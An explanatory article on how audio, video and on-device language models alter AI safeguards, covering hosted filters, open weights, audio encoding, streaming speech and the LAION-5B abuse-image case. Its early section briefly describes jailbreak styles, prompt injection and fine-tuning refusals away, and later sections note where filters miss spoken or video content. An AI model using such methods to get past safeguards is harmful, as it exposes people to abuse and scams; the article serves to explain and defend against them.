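# Multimodal and On-Device Language Models: What Changes for Safety When AI Takes In and Produces Audio and Video

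## What are multimodal and on-device models, and what protects users of a hosted text model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The first widely used models read and wrote only text. They were also *hosted models*, meaning that they ran on servers their makers controlled and people used them over the internet.

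Many models are now *multimodal*, meaning they take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Small models, called *on-device models*, also now run on the user's own phone or computer, often with no connection to the maker while they work. Developers built most of their protections against misuse for text models running on their own servers. Whether a protection still works after either change depends largely on whether it is part of the model or of the service around it.

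### How a model produces an answer, or a refusal

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In a multimodal model, a token can also be a slice of sound or a patch of an image. The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Google DeepMind reports a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens for Gemma 4, its family of small and mid-sized models. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability near 1 and almost every other token a probability near 0. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

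The model's *parameters*, or *weights*, are the numbers that govern this arithmetic. During training, the model makes predictions about enormous quantities of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. The result is in practice a large file. The biggest Gemma 4 model has 30.7 billion weights and the smallest about 5 billion. Anyone who has the file and a machine with enough memory can run the model.

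After this stage, a model will continue almost any text plausibly, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers then use *safety training*, in which they first show the model examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. Next, they let it answer more requests and reward the answers preferred by human raters or by software standing in for them. Both steps change the weights until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request.

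A refusal is a prediction like any other, not the result of checking a list of forbidden subjects, so people can get around it. A *jailbreak* is a request disguised so that the model gives an answer it was trained to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes requests in Morse code, requests in Swahili, and a harmful task split into innocent-looking questions. Many current models resist most of these, but attackers keep finding new ones. In a related attack, *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in a web page, picture or recording, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Anyone who can alter the weights can remove the refusals more directly, by training the model further.

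### One request on a hosted service

Suppose a ChatGPT user, who may or may not be a virologist, asks for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a flagship model that the company released in September 2026, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the help that ordinary users should not get. The request has to pass through several layers of safeguards before the user can get an answer.

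The first concerns the account. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user stated. When the estimate is uncertain, the service applies its protections for teenagers, which limit content such as gore, sexual role play and extreme dieting advice. Adults misjudged by the system can send a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona deletes these within seven days and does not pass them on, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also trusts some accounts more than others. Vetted life-science organisations can get fuller answers about sensitive biology, and OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting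 for users it considers risky.

The input filter comes next. With Astra, a fast classifier determines only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or computer security, and a slower, more careful model judges any message that does. Both are *guard models*, separate models that classify requests or answers as allowed or not. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which many classifiers run at once, each for one type of harm. When one detects an apparent attempt to produce spam or malware, the service can steer the model's reply with added instructions or stop it altogether. Anthropic also compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known child sexual abuse material (*CSAM*), and OpenAI scans images and files that arrive through its programming interface.

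The request then reaches the main model, which may refuse. To measure this layer alone, OpenAI switched off the filters and sent Astra a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other models. Astra refused 97.3% of those about high-risk biology, so its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer, was 2.7%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8% of the same prompts, but the comparison favors Astra because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a lower refusal rate in its own test. Astra in a safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought deserved refusal and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. About one in six of the requests it should have refused therefore got some kind of answer, though such answers can vary a lot in how dangerous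 they are.

If the model begins to answer, an output filter examines the text as it appears. The slower guard model classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if that type is serious enough. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that check the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes. When those numbers resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the service pauses the answer while a second check runs.

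The provider can also keep a record of the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of requests from other companies' software for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI may also keep "temporary" ChatGPT conversations, which don't appear in the user's history, for 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

Providers want these logs because some misuse is visible only across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools might notice. Many business customers dislike having their data stored. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of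 using its most capable models, while OpenAI devised a system in which the data can stay on the customer's own infrastructure. Automated monitoring in OpenAI's system looks across conversations and sends the company only a narrow warning signal.

Providers can act against an account that shows a suspicious pattern. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, cut off sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Anthropic issues warnings, closes accounts in severe cases, and tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. A ban works only because the user needs the provider's servers to use the model.

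For the same reason, the provider can change or remove the model for everybody at once. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic loosened a biology filter that had been diverting too many harmless questions from its Claude Fable 5 model to a less capable one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut such diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Users had nothing to install. OpenAI (2026) removed the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having restored it once before after some subscribers asked for it back. OpenAI's *Deprecations* is a running list of shutdown dates for models that developers use. OpenAI retired these models for commercial reasons, but a provider could withdraw a dangerous model in the same way.

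Of the safeguards that the virus question met, only the refusal and the gaps in knowledge left by filtering the training data are in the model's weights. The service provides the account checks, filters, logs, bans and the ability to withdraw the model. A few safeguards depend on both the weights and the service. Astra's more cautious manner with teenagers is in its weights, but the service has to supply the information that the user is probably a teenager. The classifiers that read the model's internal numbers are separate programs, which OpenAI has to train again for each model. Someone who copies the weights to another machine therefore gets the refusals without the safeguards that the service runs.

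### From text to video, and from servers to phones

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, handled only text, and so did ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that could take in images, and ChatGPT users got that feature in September. In early spoken conversations, one program turned speech into text, the language model answered in text, and another program read the answer aloud. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, handled text, images and sound in a single network. Its live speech mode became generally available to paying subscribers that autumn.

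An *omni model* handles text, images, sound and often video in a single, jointly trained network. Many multimodal models take in sound or pictures through an *encoder*, a network that turns raw sound or pixels into embeddings that the language model can process alongside those of words. In May 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presented a model that accepts any mixture of text, images, audio and video and produces video, although at launch the only audio it accepted was voice references.

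Video of this quality makes it easier to produce a *deepfake*, generated or altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't. Google let users create videos with a digital version of their own voice and likeness, but held back a feature for changing the speech in existing videos while it studied how to offer it responsibly. It also puts a *watermark* in every video the model makes, a hidden signal that software can later use to recognise the file. Developers can also attach a *provenance record*, signed data showing where a file came from and how it was edited. Both safeguards are meant to work after material has left the service, a problem that text filters hardly address.

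The move to phones took about the same time. Google put a small model, Gemini Nano, on its Pixel 8 Pro phone in December 2023, and Apple released its own on-device model for recent iPhones in October 2024. By 2026, phones could run multimodal models. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* describes a version of Gemma 4 that takes in text, images and sound on a phone with 6 gigabytes of working memory. It fits because *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits, compresses the model to about 1.3 gigabytes. It accepts up to 30 seconds of sound, or a minute of video at one frame per second, and writes only text. Gemini Omni, which produces video, runs on Google's servers.

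### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

"Local", "on-device" and "open" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The differences matter for safeguards, and there are three arrangements to distinguish.

In the hosted arrangement, the weights stay with the provider and the user sees only the answers. In the second, the model runs on the phone as a closed component of the operating system. Gemini Nano, the largest example with an available figure, runs on more than 140 million Android devices, where it suggests replies and summarises recordings. Its weights are on the phone, but Google does not offer them for people to download and alter, and it can replace the model through an update.

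An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Gemma 4 is an example, and its licence permits commercial use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that "open source" is usually too strong a term for such models, because most developers release the weights without the training code or data. A company can also run an open-weight model on rented servers instead of on a phone and add filters and user accounts, in which case its customers are using a hosted service.

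Part of the confusion arises because one model can reach phones by two routes. The Decoder reports that the two smallest Gemma 4 models are the basis of the next Gemini Nano, so close relatives of a model that anyone may alter will also ship inside Android.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, adding filters becomes the job of whoever runs the model. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without filters and found few violations of its content policies, though its summary of those results covers text and image prompts, not spoken ones. It encourages developers who build on the model to add their own safeguards, but nothing obliges people who download it to do so. Websites that distribute a model can take it down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working and the developer cannot force a correction on them. People have long disputed whether the benefits of open release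 justify this loss of control.

The table shows the protections each arrangement starts with. In the middle column, much depends on what the phone or app maker chooses to include.

| Safeguard | Hosted | On-device, closed | Open-weight, run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusals from safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone trains them away |
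| Account and age checks | Yes | Only through the device or app | Only if someone adds them |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Only if the maker ships them | Only if someone adds them |
| Logs the developer can search | Yes, often for 30 days | Few or none | None |
| Bans | Yes | Only through the device or app account | No |
| Updates | At once, for everyone | When the device installs them | Only for those who choose the new version |
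| Withdrawal of the model | Yes | Possible through an update | No |

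## How does a model take in and produce sound and video?

Many models that accept sound and video, such as Gemma 4, can answer only in writing. Just three of Gemma 4's five sizes accept sound, according to Google DeepMind. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, a hosted model from 2026, can answer in speech as well as writing. Google's Gemini Omni produces video with a soundtrack, as does Veo 3.1, an earlier Google video generator.

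| Model | Takes in | Produces | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B | Text, images, video frames, sound | Text | The user's own device or a server |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B and 31B | Text, images, video frames | Text | A powerful computer or a server |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Text, images, video, sound | Text and speech | Alibaba's servers |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Text, images, video, sound (only voice references at launch) | Video with sound | Google's servers |
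| Veo 3.1 | Text, images | Video with sound | Google's servers |

Getting sound into a language model and getting it out are separate engineering problems. How a developer solves each one determines what a safety filter can examine.

### Three ways to take in speech

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Gemma 4 uses 16,000 samples a second. A language model works on embeddings, so something has to turn the samples into embeddings first.

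The oldest way to handle speech, used in ChatGPT's first voice feature, is to have a speech-recognition program transcribe it for the language model. A plain transcript loses almost everything except the words, such as whether the speaker sounds frightened or sarcastic, whether the voice is a child's, and what is happening in the background. The safety advantage of a transcript is that the filter and the model receive the same input. A guard model built for typed requests can check the transcript before the main model starts, and the provider can store and search it.

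A developer can instead use an encoder. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, do this for both sound and images. (The "E" stands for "effective": E2B has about 5.1 billion parameters, but most of the arithmetic uses only 2.3 billion of them, and the rest are in lookup tables.) The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the design. Software first measures the sound's energy in a range of pitch bands. An encoder with 305 million parameters then shortens the resulting sequence of measurements, combines information across time and outputs one embedding for every 40 milliseconds of sound. Another encoder, with 150 million parameters, turns images into embeddings. The 26B A4B and 31B models use a larger image encoder, with 550 million parameters, and don't accept sound.

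These embeddings can carry tone, background noise and traits of the speaker if the encoder preserves them. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, correctly identified the speaker's gender in 99.6% of one set of recordings and estimated their age to within five years in 36%.

The embeddings are harder to filter than a transcript. Every text token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, so software can always convert text input back into words. Gemma 4's sound embeddings have no such vocabulary, and two recordings of the same word produce different numbers, so a text filter can't be applied to them. The developer can run a classifier on the recording, or run a separate speech recogniser to produce a transcript for the filter. The filter then receives a different input from the model, so if the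 recogniser gets a word wrong or misses a quiet second voice, the filter can approve a sentence that differs from what the model received. Filtering the answer is no harder than before, since Gemma 4 writes only text.

Gemma 4 12B has no encoder for sound or images. It multiplies each 40 milliseconds of sound, or 640 samples, by a single matrix of learned weights to get a list of 3,840 numbers, the same length as the model's embeddings. That matrix has about 2.5 million weights (640 × 3,840), less than 1% of the size of the encoder it replaces. For images, the software cuts a picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, according to *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), Hugging Face's documentation for running the model with a widely used software library. With three colour values per pixel, each square is a list of 6,912 numbers, which a small module projects to the same length of 3,840.

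Google made this change because separate encoders add delay and use more memory, according to its *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Some other models still use encoders. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) presented a family of open-weight models with about 2 billion parameters each and newly built encoders for sound and vision.

Projecting raw sound into the language model discards very little, except perhaps some information about absolute loudness. Any further loss happens inside the language model. A filter can still check the recording, a parallel transcript or the written answer, but there is no encoder output to check. The only other place to check is the language model's own layers, which raises the question of where in those layers the sound turns into words.

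### Where sound becomes words

Two research groups studied this question in Gemma 4 12B. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi B. S. and colleagues (2026) ran 4,620 recorded sentences through the model and trained separate *probes* on the output of each of its 48 layers. Probes are simple classifiers trained on the numbers that a model computes at one layer, while the model's weights stay fixed. If a probe can tell "s" from "sh" at layer 11 but not at layer 1, the layers in between have made the difference easier to extract. The group also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the results did not come from the probes themselves.

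Pitch was easiest to extract at layer 4. The speaker's identity was easiest to extract at layer 6, where a probe picked the right person from a known group 99.7% of the time. Individual speech sounds were barely detectable in the embeddings that enter the first layer, with a score of 0.04 out of 1, and most detectable at layer 11, with a score of 0.65 across 57 sounds. The beginnings of words were also most detectable at layer 11. Much of the detail faded after that. By layer 24 the probe could identify the speaker only 1.6% of the time, but the speaker's gender remained almost perfectly detectable through the last layer, and some information about pitch also survived.

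Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, measured how closely each layer's numbers matched known descriptions of the speech. They placed the transition slightly earlier. The match peaked at layer 8 for speech sounds and layer 9 for words, and it grew from layer 10 for the meaning of the whole sentence. Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from the company Thinking Machines, showed nearly the same order. The two groups used different methods and different versions of Gemma 4 12B, so a gap of three layers is not a serious conflict. In both results, the step from sound to words falls in the first quarter of the network.

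Harwath and colleagues also tested whether the early layers behave like a separate encoder. They used 1,142 multiple-choice questions that required both a picture and a recording to answer. They sent the question, picture and recording through the early layers separately, joined the results at a chosen layer and ran the remaining layers as usual. Gemma 4 12B kept roughly its normal accuracy of 40.4% when they joined the inputs as late as layer 12. Accuracy fell when they joined them later, eventually to 25%, the level of guessing. The model had in effect learned its own encoder during training, and sound and text hardly influence each other before layer 12.

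This learned encoder is not very efficient. The first 12 layers contain 2.73 billion parameters, yet Harwath and colleagues trained a separate network about 7% of that size to do most of the same work on sound. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Harwath and colleagues cite a benchmark by James Ding in which the 12B model got 23.9% of words wrong on one set of recordings, about twice the error rate of the two smaller models with encoders. Google DeepMind reports that the 12B model made the fewest errors of the three on a different test, about 7% compared with 8% and 9%, though its average leaves out Chinese.

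The probe results suggest that a classifier attached around layers 8 to 11 could detect forbidden spoken requests without a transcript, much like the classifiers OpenAI runs on its models' internal numbers. Neither group built such a filter, and Rahul and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information is available at a layer, not whether the model uses it.

### Why models skip most of a video

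Gemma 4 turns each slice of 640 samples into one token, so the cost of sound is easy to work out:

16,000 samples per second ÷ 640 samples per token = 25 tokens per second

25 tokens per second × 60 seconds = 1,500 tokens per minute

Google's *Audio understanding*, a guide for developers, gives the same rate of 25 tokens per second and a limit of 30 seconds, or 750 tokens, per clip. A minute of speech at 150 words per minute is about 200 tokens as text, so the audio uses about seven times as many tokens as a transcript.

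Every model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. The limit is 128,000 tokens for E2B and E4B and 256,000 for the larger Gemma 4 models. Longer inputs also need more memory and computation. To save both, most layers in Gemma 4 combine each token only with others nearby, within a window of 512 tokens in the two small models and 1,024 in the rest. These windows hold about 20 and 41 seconds of sound, respectively. Every fifth layer in E2B, and every sixth in the other models, covers the entire input.

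A developer can also make each token cover more time. Qwen3.5-Omni uses one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, or 375 a minute. Ten hours of sound takes 225,000 tokens, which fits in the model's 256,000-token context window. The same recording would take 900,000 tokens at Gemma 4's rate.

Video takes far more tokens than sound. Gemma 4 treats video as a series of still pictures, and the models that accept sound receive it separately. The developer chooses how many tokens to use for each picture, from 70 to 1,120. The table shows how many tokens a one-minute video takes at Gemma 4's usual rate of one frame a second, and how many it would take to use every frame of an ordinary video at 30 frames a second. Sound would add 1,500 tokens in either case.

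| Tokens per frame | 1 frame a second | 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4,200 | 126,000 |
| 280 (the default) | 16,800 | 504,000 |
| 1,120 | 67,200 | 2,016,000 |

At 30 frames a second, a minute of video would fill nearly the whole context window of the small models even at the coarsest setting, and at the finest it would need almost eight times the largest window. Neighbouring frames are usually almost identical, so the model can skip most of them without missing much. Google DeepMind recommends the lower settings for video. The one-minute limit on video seems flexible. Google's *Gemma 4 12B The Developer Guide* describes giving the 12B model about five minutes of a recorded presentation, at one frame a second with sound, and asking a question about it.

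Sampling leaves gaps, so a picture that appears for a third of a second between two sampled frames never reaches the model. The low settings also shrink each frame. At 70 tokens, a frame has about 161,000 pixels, according to Hugging Face, while a full high-definition frame has about 2.1 million. Small print that a person could read on the screen may disappear. A safety filter for video therefore has to examine the same frames as the model, at the same resolution, or it may approve something different from what the model receives.

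### Speaking before the answer is finished

Text-to-speech programs can read out a finished answer, but waiting for the whole answer slows a conversation. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that starts speaking before its answer is finished. Its two main parts are called Thinker and Talker. Thinker takes in the user's text, sound and pictures and writes an answer in text. Talker receives that text as it is written and produces speech tokens. It also receives some of Thinker's internal representations of the conversation, which it uses to adjust the loudness, rhythm and emotion of the speech.

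A speech token is an entry in a numbered list of sound patterns, called a codebook. One entry is too crude to reproduce a voice, so for each brief moment of speech the model picks one entry from each of several codebooks. The first entry gives an approximation, and each further entry corrects some of the remaining error. A small additional network predicts these corrections. A decoder then turns the entries into a sound wave. The decoder needs only the entries for the current and earlier moments, so playback can begin while Thinker is still generating text.

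The Qwen Team calculates that the larger version of the model produces its first text token 162 milliseconds after a spoken request and its first playable sound after 435 milliseconds. The smaller version needs 235 milliseconds for the first sound. These figures assume one request at a time. With eight at once, the larger version takes 955 milliseconds, or nearly two seconds if the request includes video.

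Keeping text and speech synchronized is difficult because a short piece of text can take many speech tokens to pronounce. Earlier versions of Qwen3.5-Omni sometimes skipped words or misread numbers. Qwen3.5-Omni puts text and speech tokens into one sequence and limits how much speech the model can produce for the text so far. If an answer has 20 text tokens and 100 speech tokens, the overall ratio is five speech tokens per text token, and the model can't exceed that ratio at any point in the sequence. After four text tokens, it can have produced at most 20 speech tokens.

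This design gives an output filter some text to check but little time, because most of the answer does not exist yet when the first syllable plays. The provider can hold back each sentence until it passes the filter, which slows the conversation down. Or it can play the sound immediately and cut the answer off if something harmful appears, but by then the user has heard the beginning.

A text filter also misses everything that Talker adds. Talker has its own instructions about which voice to use, and these can include a user-supplied recording of a voice to imitate. The text "I've had an accident and need money" is the same whether Talker uses a stock voice or imitates the listener's daughter.

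### Producing video

Most video generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. During training, software takes a real video *x* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

noisy video = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the original remains. The network receives the noisy video, its noise level and usually a written caption, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times. An embedding of the user's request guides each step. Many systems work on a compressed version of the video and expand it to full size at the end. They typically generate the frames of a clip together, whereas the words of a text answer appear one after another.

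A model that generates video can't skip frames the way a model taking in video can. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a version of Google's model that generates and edits 15-second clips. At 24 frames a second, a clip that long has 360 frames, of which Gemma 4 would normally process 15.

Many video generators are separate from the language model that users talk to. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Omni* lists Veo for video and Lyria for music as specialised models, apart from the main Gemini model. Veo 3.1 worked only from written prompts and images, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video*. When a chatbot passes a written description to a separate generator, the chatbot can refuse, and a text filter can check the description before it reaches the generator. An ordinary diffusion model cannot refuse, because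 it turns noise into a video whatever the prompt. Anyone who runs the generator without the chatbot loses those refusals, and the only protection left is whatever comes from filtering the training data.

Gemini Omni combines taking in and producing sound and video more closely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes it as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and does not mention diffusion. It may still use diffusion, since a transformer can serve as the network that removes noise in a diffusion model. The wider range of inputs makes requests harder to check. Whether "Put him in the second clip" is harmless depends on who he is and what the clip shows, so a filter has to examine the uploaded media along with the words. Checking the result is easier than with live speech in one respect, because the service can finish a clip and inspect all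 its frames and its soundtrack before the user sees any of it.

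## What new problems come with training on images, recordings and video?

A model can learn to write from text alone, but to connect words with pictures or sounds it needs examples that pair them. Developers collect pictures with captions, speech with transcripts, and video with its soundtrack and a description. Many captions are *alt text*, the short descriptions that website authors attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. Developers also use *synthetic media*, which are captions, pictures or recordings that other models produced. All of this data is harder to check than web pages, and much of it contains the faces and voices of people who never agreed to its use.

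### What developers disclose

For the models it released in 2025, Apple (2025) used its own web crawler to gather over 10 billion pairs of images and alt text. It added 175 million web documents containing more than 550 million images, which were kept in their original positions in the text. Web captions are usually short, so Apple used a captioning model to write over 5 billion fuller descriptions. It also licensed some material and created charts by having language models invent the data and write the code to draw them. Its filters removed some kinds of personal information, profanity and "unsafe material".

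Apple disclosed less about the next generation, which also handles audio. Its 2026 overview lists only the types of sources: public information, licensed or purchased data, open datasets, "dedicated studies" and synthetic data.

Google DeepMind discloses even less about Gemma 4's training data. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists web documents, code, images and audio, all collected up to January 2025, but names no sources and gives no amounts. The company's filters target unsafe content, certain personal information and "recitation", which is the model repeating its training material. Neither company reports how many items its filters removed or missed, so outsiders cannot judge how well the filtering worked.

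### Why text filters are not enough

Images are harder to search than text because a developer can't look for a word in them, and their captions often leave out what matters. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automatic ways to find pictures of children in a dataset. On one set of 10,000 images, the best method that used only captions found 59% of those showing children, and the best that used only the images found 88%. A combination of the two found 94%, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children.

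That combination took about 0.17 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, so one processor would need about ten years to check a dataset of two billion images. Video takes longer because an hour sampled at one frame a second has 3,600 frames. Checking them would take about ten minutes, so a million hours of video would take one processor 19 years. A developer can use many processors at once, but has to pay for them.

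Sound and picture can also change each other's meaning. Footage of a running crowd can be harmless, and so can the sound of gunfire, which might come from a shooting range, but a video with both may show a massacre. A filter that scores the frames and the soundtrack separately could pass both.

The hardest material to filter is CSAM, because developers cannot lawfully collect examples to test a filter on. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online harm, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that researchers may not look for such images and must report any they come across. They rely instead on *hashes*, short digital fingerprints of images that child protection organisations have already identified.

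A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of a file, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Whoever runs the search has to decide how similar two perceptual hashes must be to count as a match, and a loose threshold matches unrelated pictures. Neither kind of hash can find an image that nobody has catalogued.

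### LAION-5B

The best-documented failure of filtering involves LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION. It listed 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions, so anyone training a model on it had to download the pictures. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it.

LAION had tried to remove illegal material before publication with software that compared each picture with a list of keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal term that offenders are unlikely to use and that an image model has hardly learned. Thiel also said that LAION could have caught every catalogued image by working with a child protection organisation from the start.

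*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search that combined four methods to find child sexual abuse material in training data. The search began in September 2023, after an outsider reported suspicious content. The first sample produced no matches, so Thiel turned to the pictures that LAION's software had rated most likely to be sexual. The team sent links to these pictures to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares perceptual hashes, so it never had to download or view them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches.

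Next, the team used the confirmed images to find others with similar embeddings. In one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The team also used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety non-profit, to look for images that no hash list contained. Finally, it compared cryptographic hashes in LAION's records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material. 404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

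LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION (2024) checked the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations, as well as hashes from Thiel, and found 2,236 matching links. Removing only these would have let anyone find the links to abuse images by comparing the old list with the new one, so LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version with 5.5 billion links.

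Thiel and LAION still disagreed about how much CSAM the original dataset had contained. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked no longer worked, and his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found. LAION called its count of 2,236 links an upper bound, since many of them were probably dead too. But the count includes only exact matches to files and links that organisations had already catalogued. It leaves out resized copies and new images, so it cannot be an upper bound on everything in the dataset.

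Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were in use. A year later, offenders still favored such models for making abuse images, according to a Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024). SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that plaintiffs added Stability AI to a class action over generated abuse images in July 2026. They allege that the company released an early Stable Diffusion model without adequate safeguards and that the model was trained on a dataset containing explicit material.

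### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible CSAM, far more than any other AI developer. The number misled people twice.

A Bloomberg investigation, carried in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), established that Amazon had found the material it reported to NCMEC while scanning public web data before training its models. None of the reports concerned AI-generated images, but NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and many people took the reports to be about such images. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traced the error to a New York Times article of July 2025.

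Nearly all of these matches turned out to be wrong. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in an April 2026 letter that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 items as CSAM. It retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. Amazon had deliberately set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything, which produced about 250 matches for each confirmed item. It had scanned billions of items, so confirmed CSAM made up at most a few items per million. LAION's count also suggests that known abuse images are a tiny share of web data, though each one records the abuse of a real child.

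The original reports were useless to investigators because they lacked the image, its hash and any indication of where Amazon had found it, according to NCMEC's reply to Pfefferkorn. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack such detail, Engadget reported in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon has since supplied web addresses for confirmed images where it had them.

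Much less is known about other developers. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported suspected CSAM in training data. Anthropic said it had reported none, and Meta would not comment on whether it had found any. An NCMEC official described the other companies' reports as "a handful", yet NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data in 2025, not including Amazon's. NCMEC does not name the companies that made these reports or say how many it has confirmed. Amazon has not disclosed which collections of web data it scanned.

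Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Outsiders cannot examine the private datasets behind most current models, so allegations about them are hard to test. For example, a proposed class action accuses xAI of training its Grok chatbot on abusive images that Grok itself had generated (Berg, 2026, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

### Faces and voices

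Lawful pictures can also harm the people in them. Thiel found many intimate photographs in LAION-5B whose subjects had probably never wanted them published. The campaign group Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links that might expose private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every match.

Personal information is harder to remove from images and recordings than from text, where a developer can delete a name or telephone number and keep the rest of the page. A face or voice can identify someone without a name, and blurring or distorting it removes much of what the model was supposed to learn. Consent is also difficult to obtain at the scale of a training set. Apple's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, but the people in a site's photographs often don't own the site and so don't get that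 choice.

A model may also *memorise* a picture and reproduce a near-copy of it, instead of only drawing on general patterns. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 images that appeared many times in its training data. They recovered about 100 near-copies, more than half of them photographs of recognisable people. This rate is very low, even though they had chosen duplicated images because those are the most likely to be memorised. Removing duplicates should therefore reduce the problem, but even a low average rate means that the model reproduces some people's photographs.

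Disputes over recordings are often about what the speaker agreed to. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the voice-generation company Lovo in 2024. They alleged that they had sold recordings after being assured these were for research or internal tests, and later found synthetic versions of their voices on sale. In July 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed most of their trademark and copyright claims but allowed claims under state law to proceed. Developers who scrape video may have no agreement with the speakers. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to get text for training GPT-4.

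### Can a model produce what it never saw?

Image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse. Similarly, a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none.

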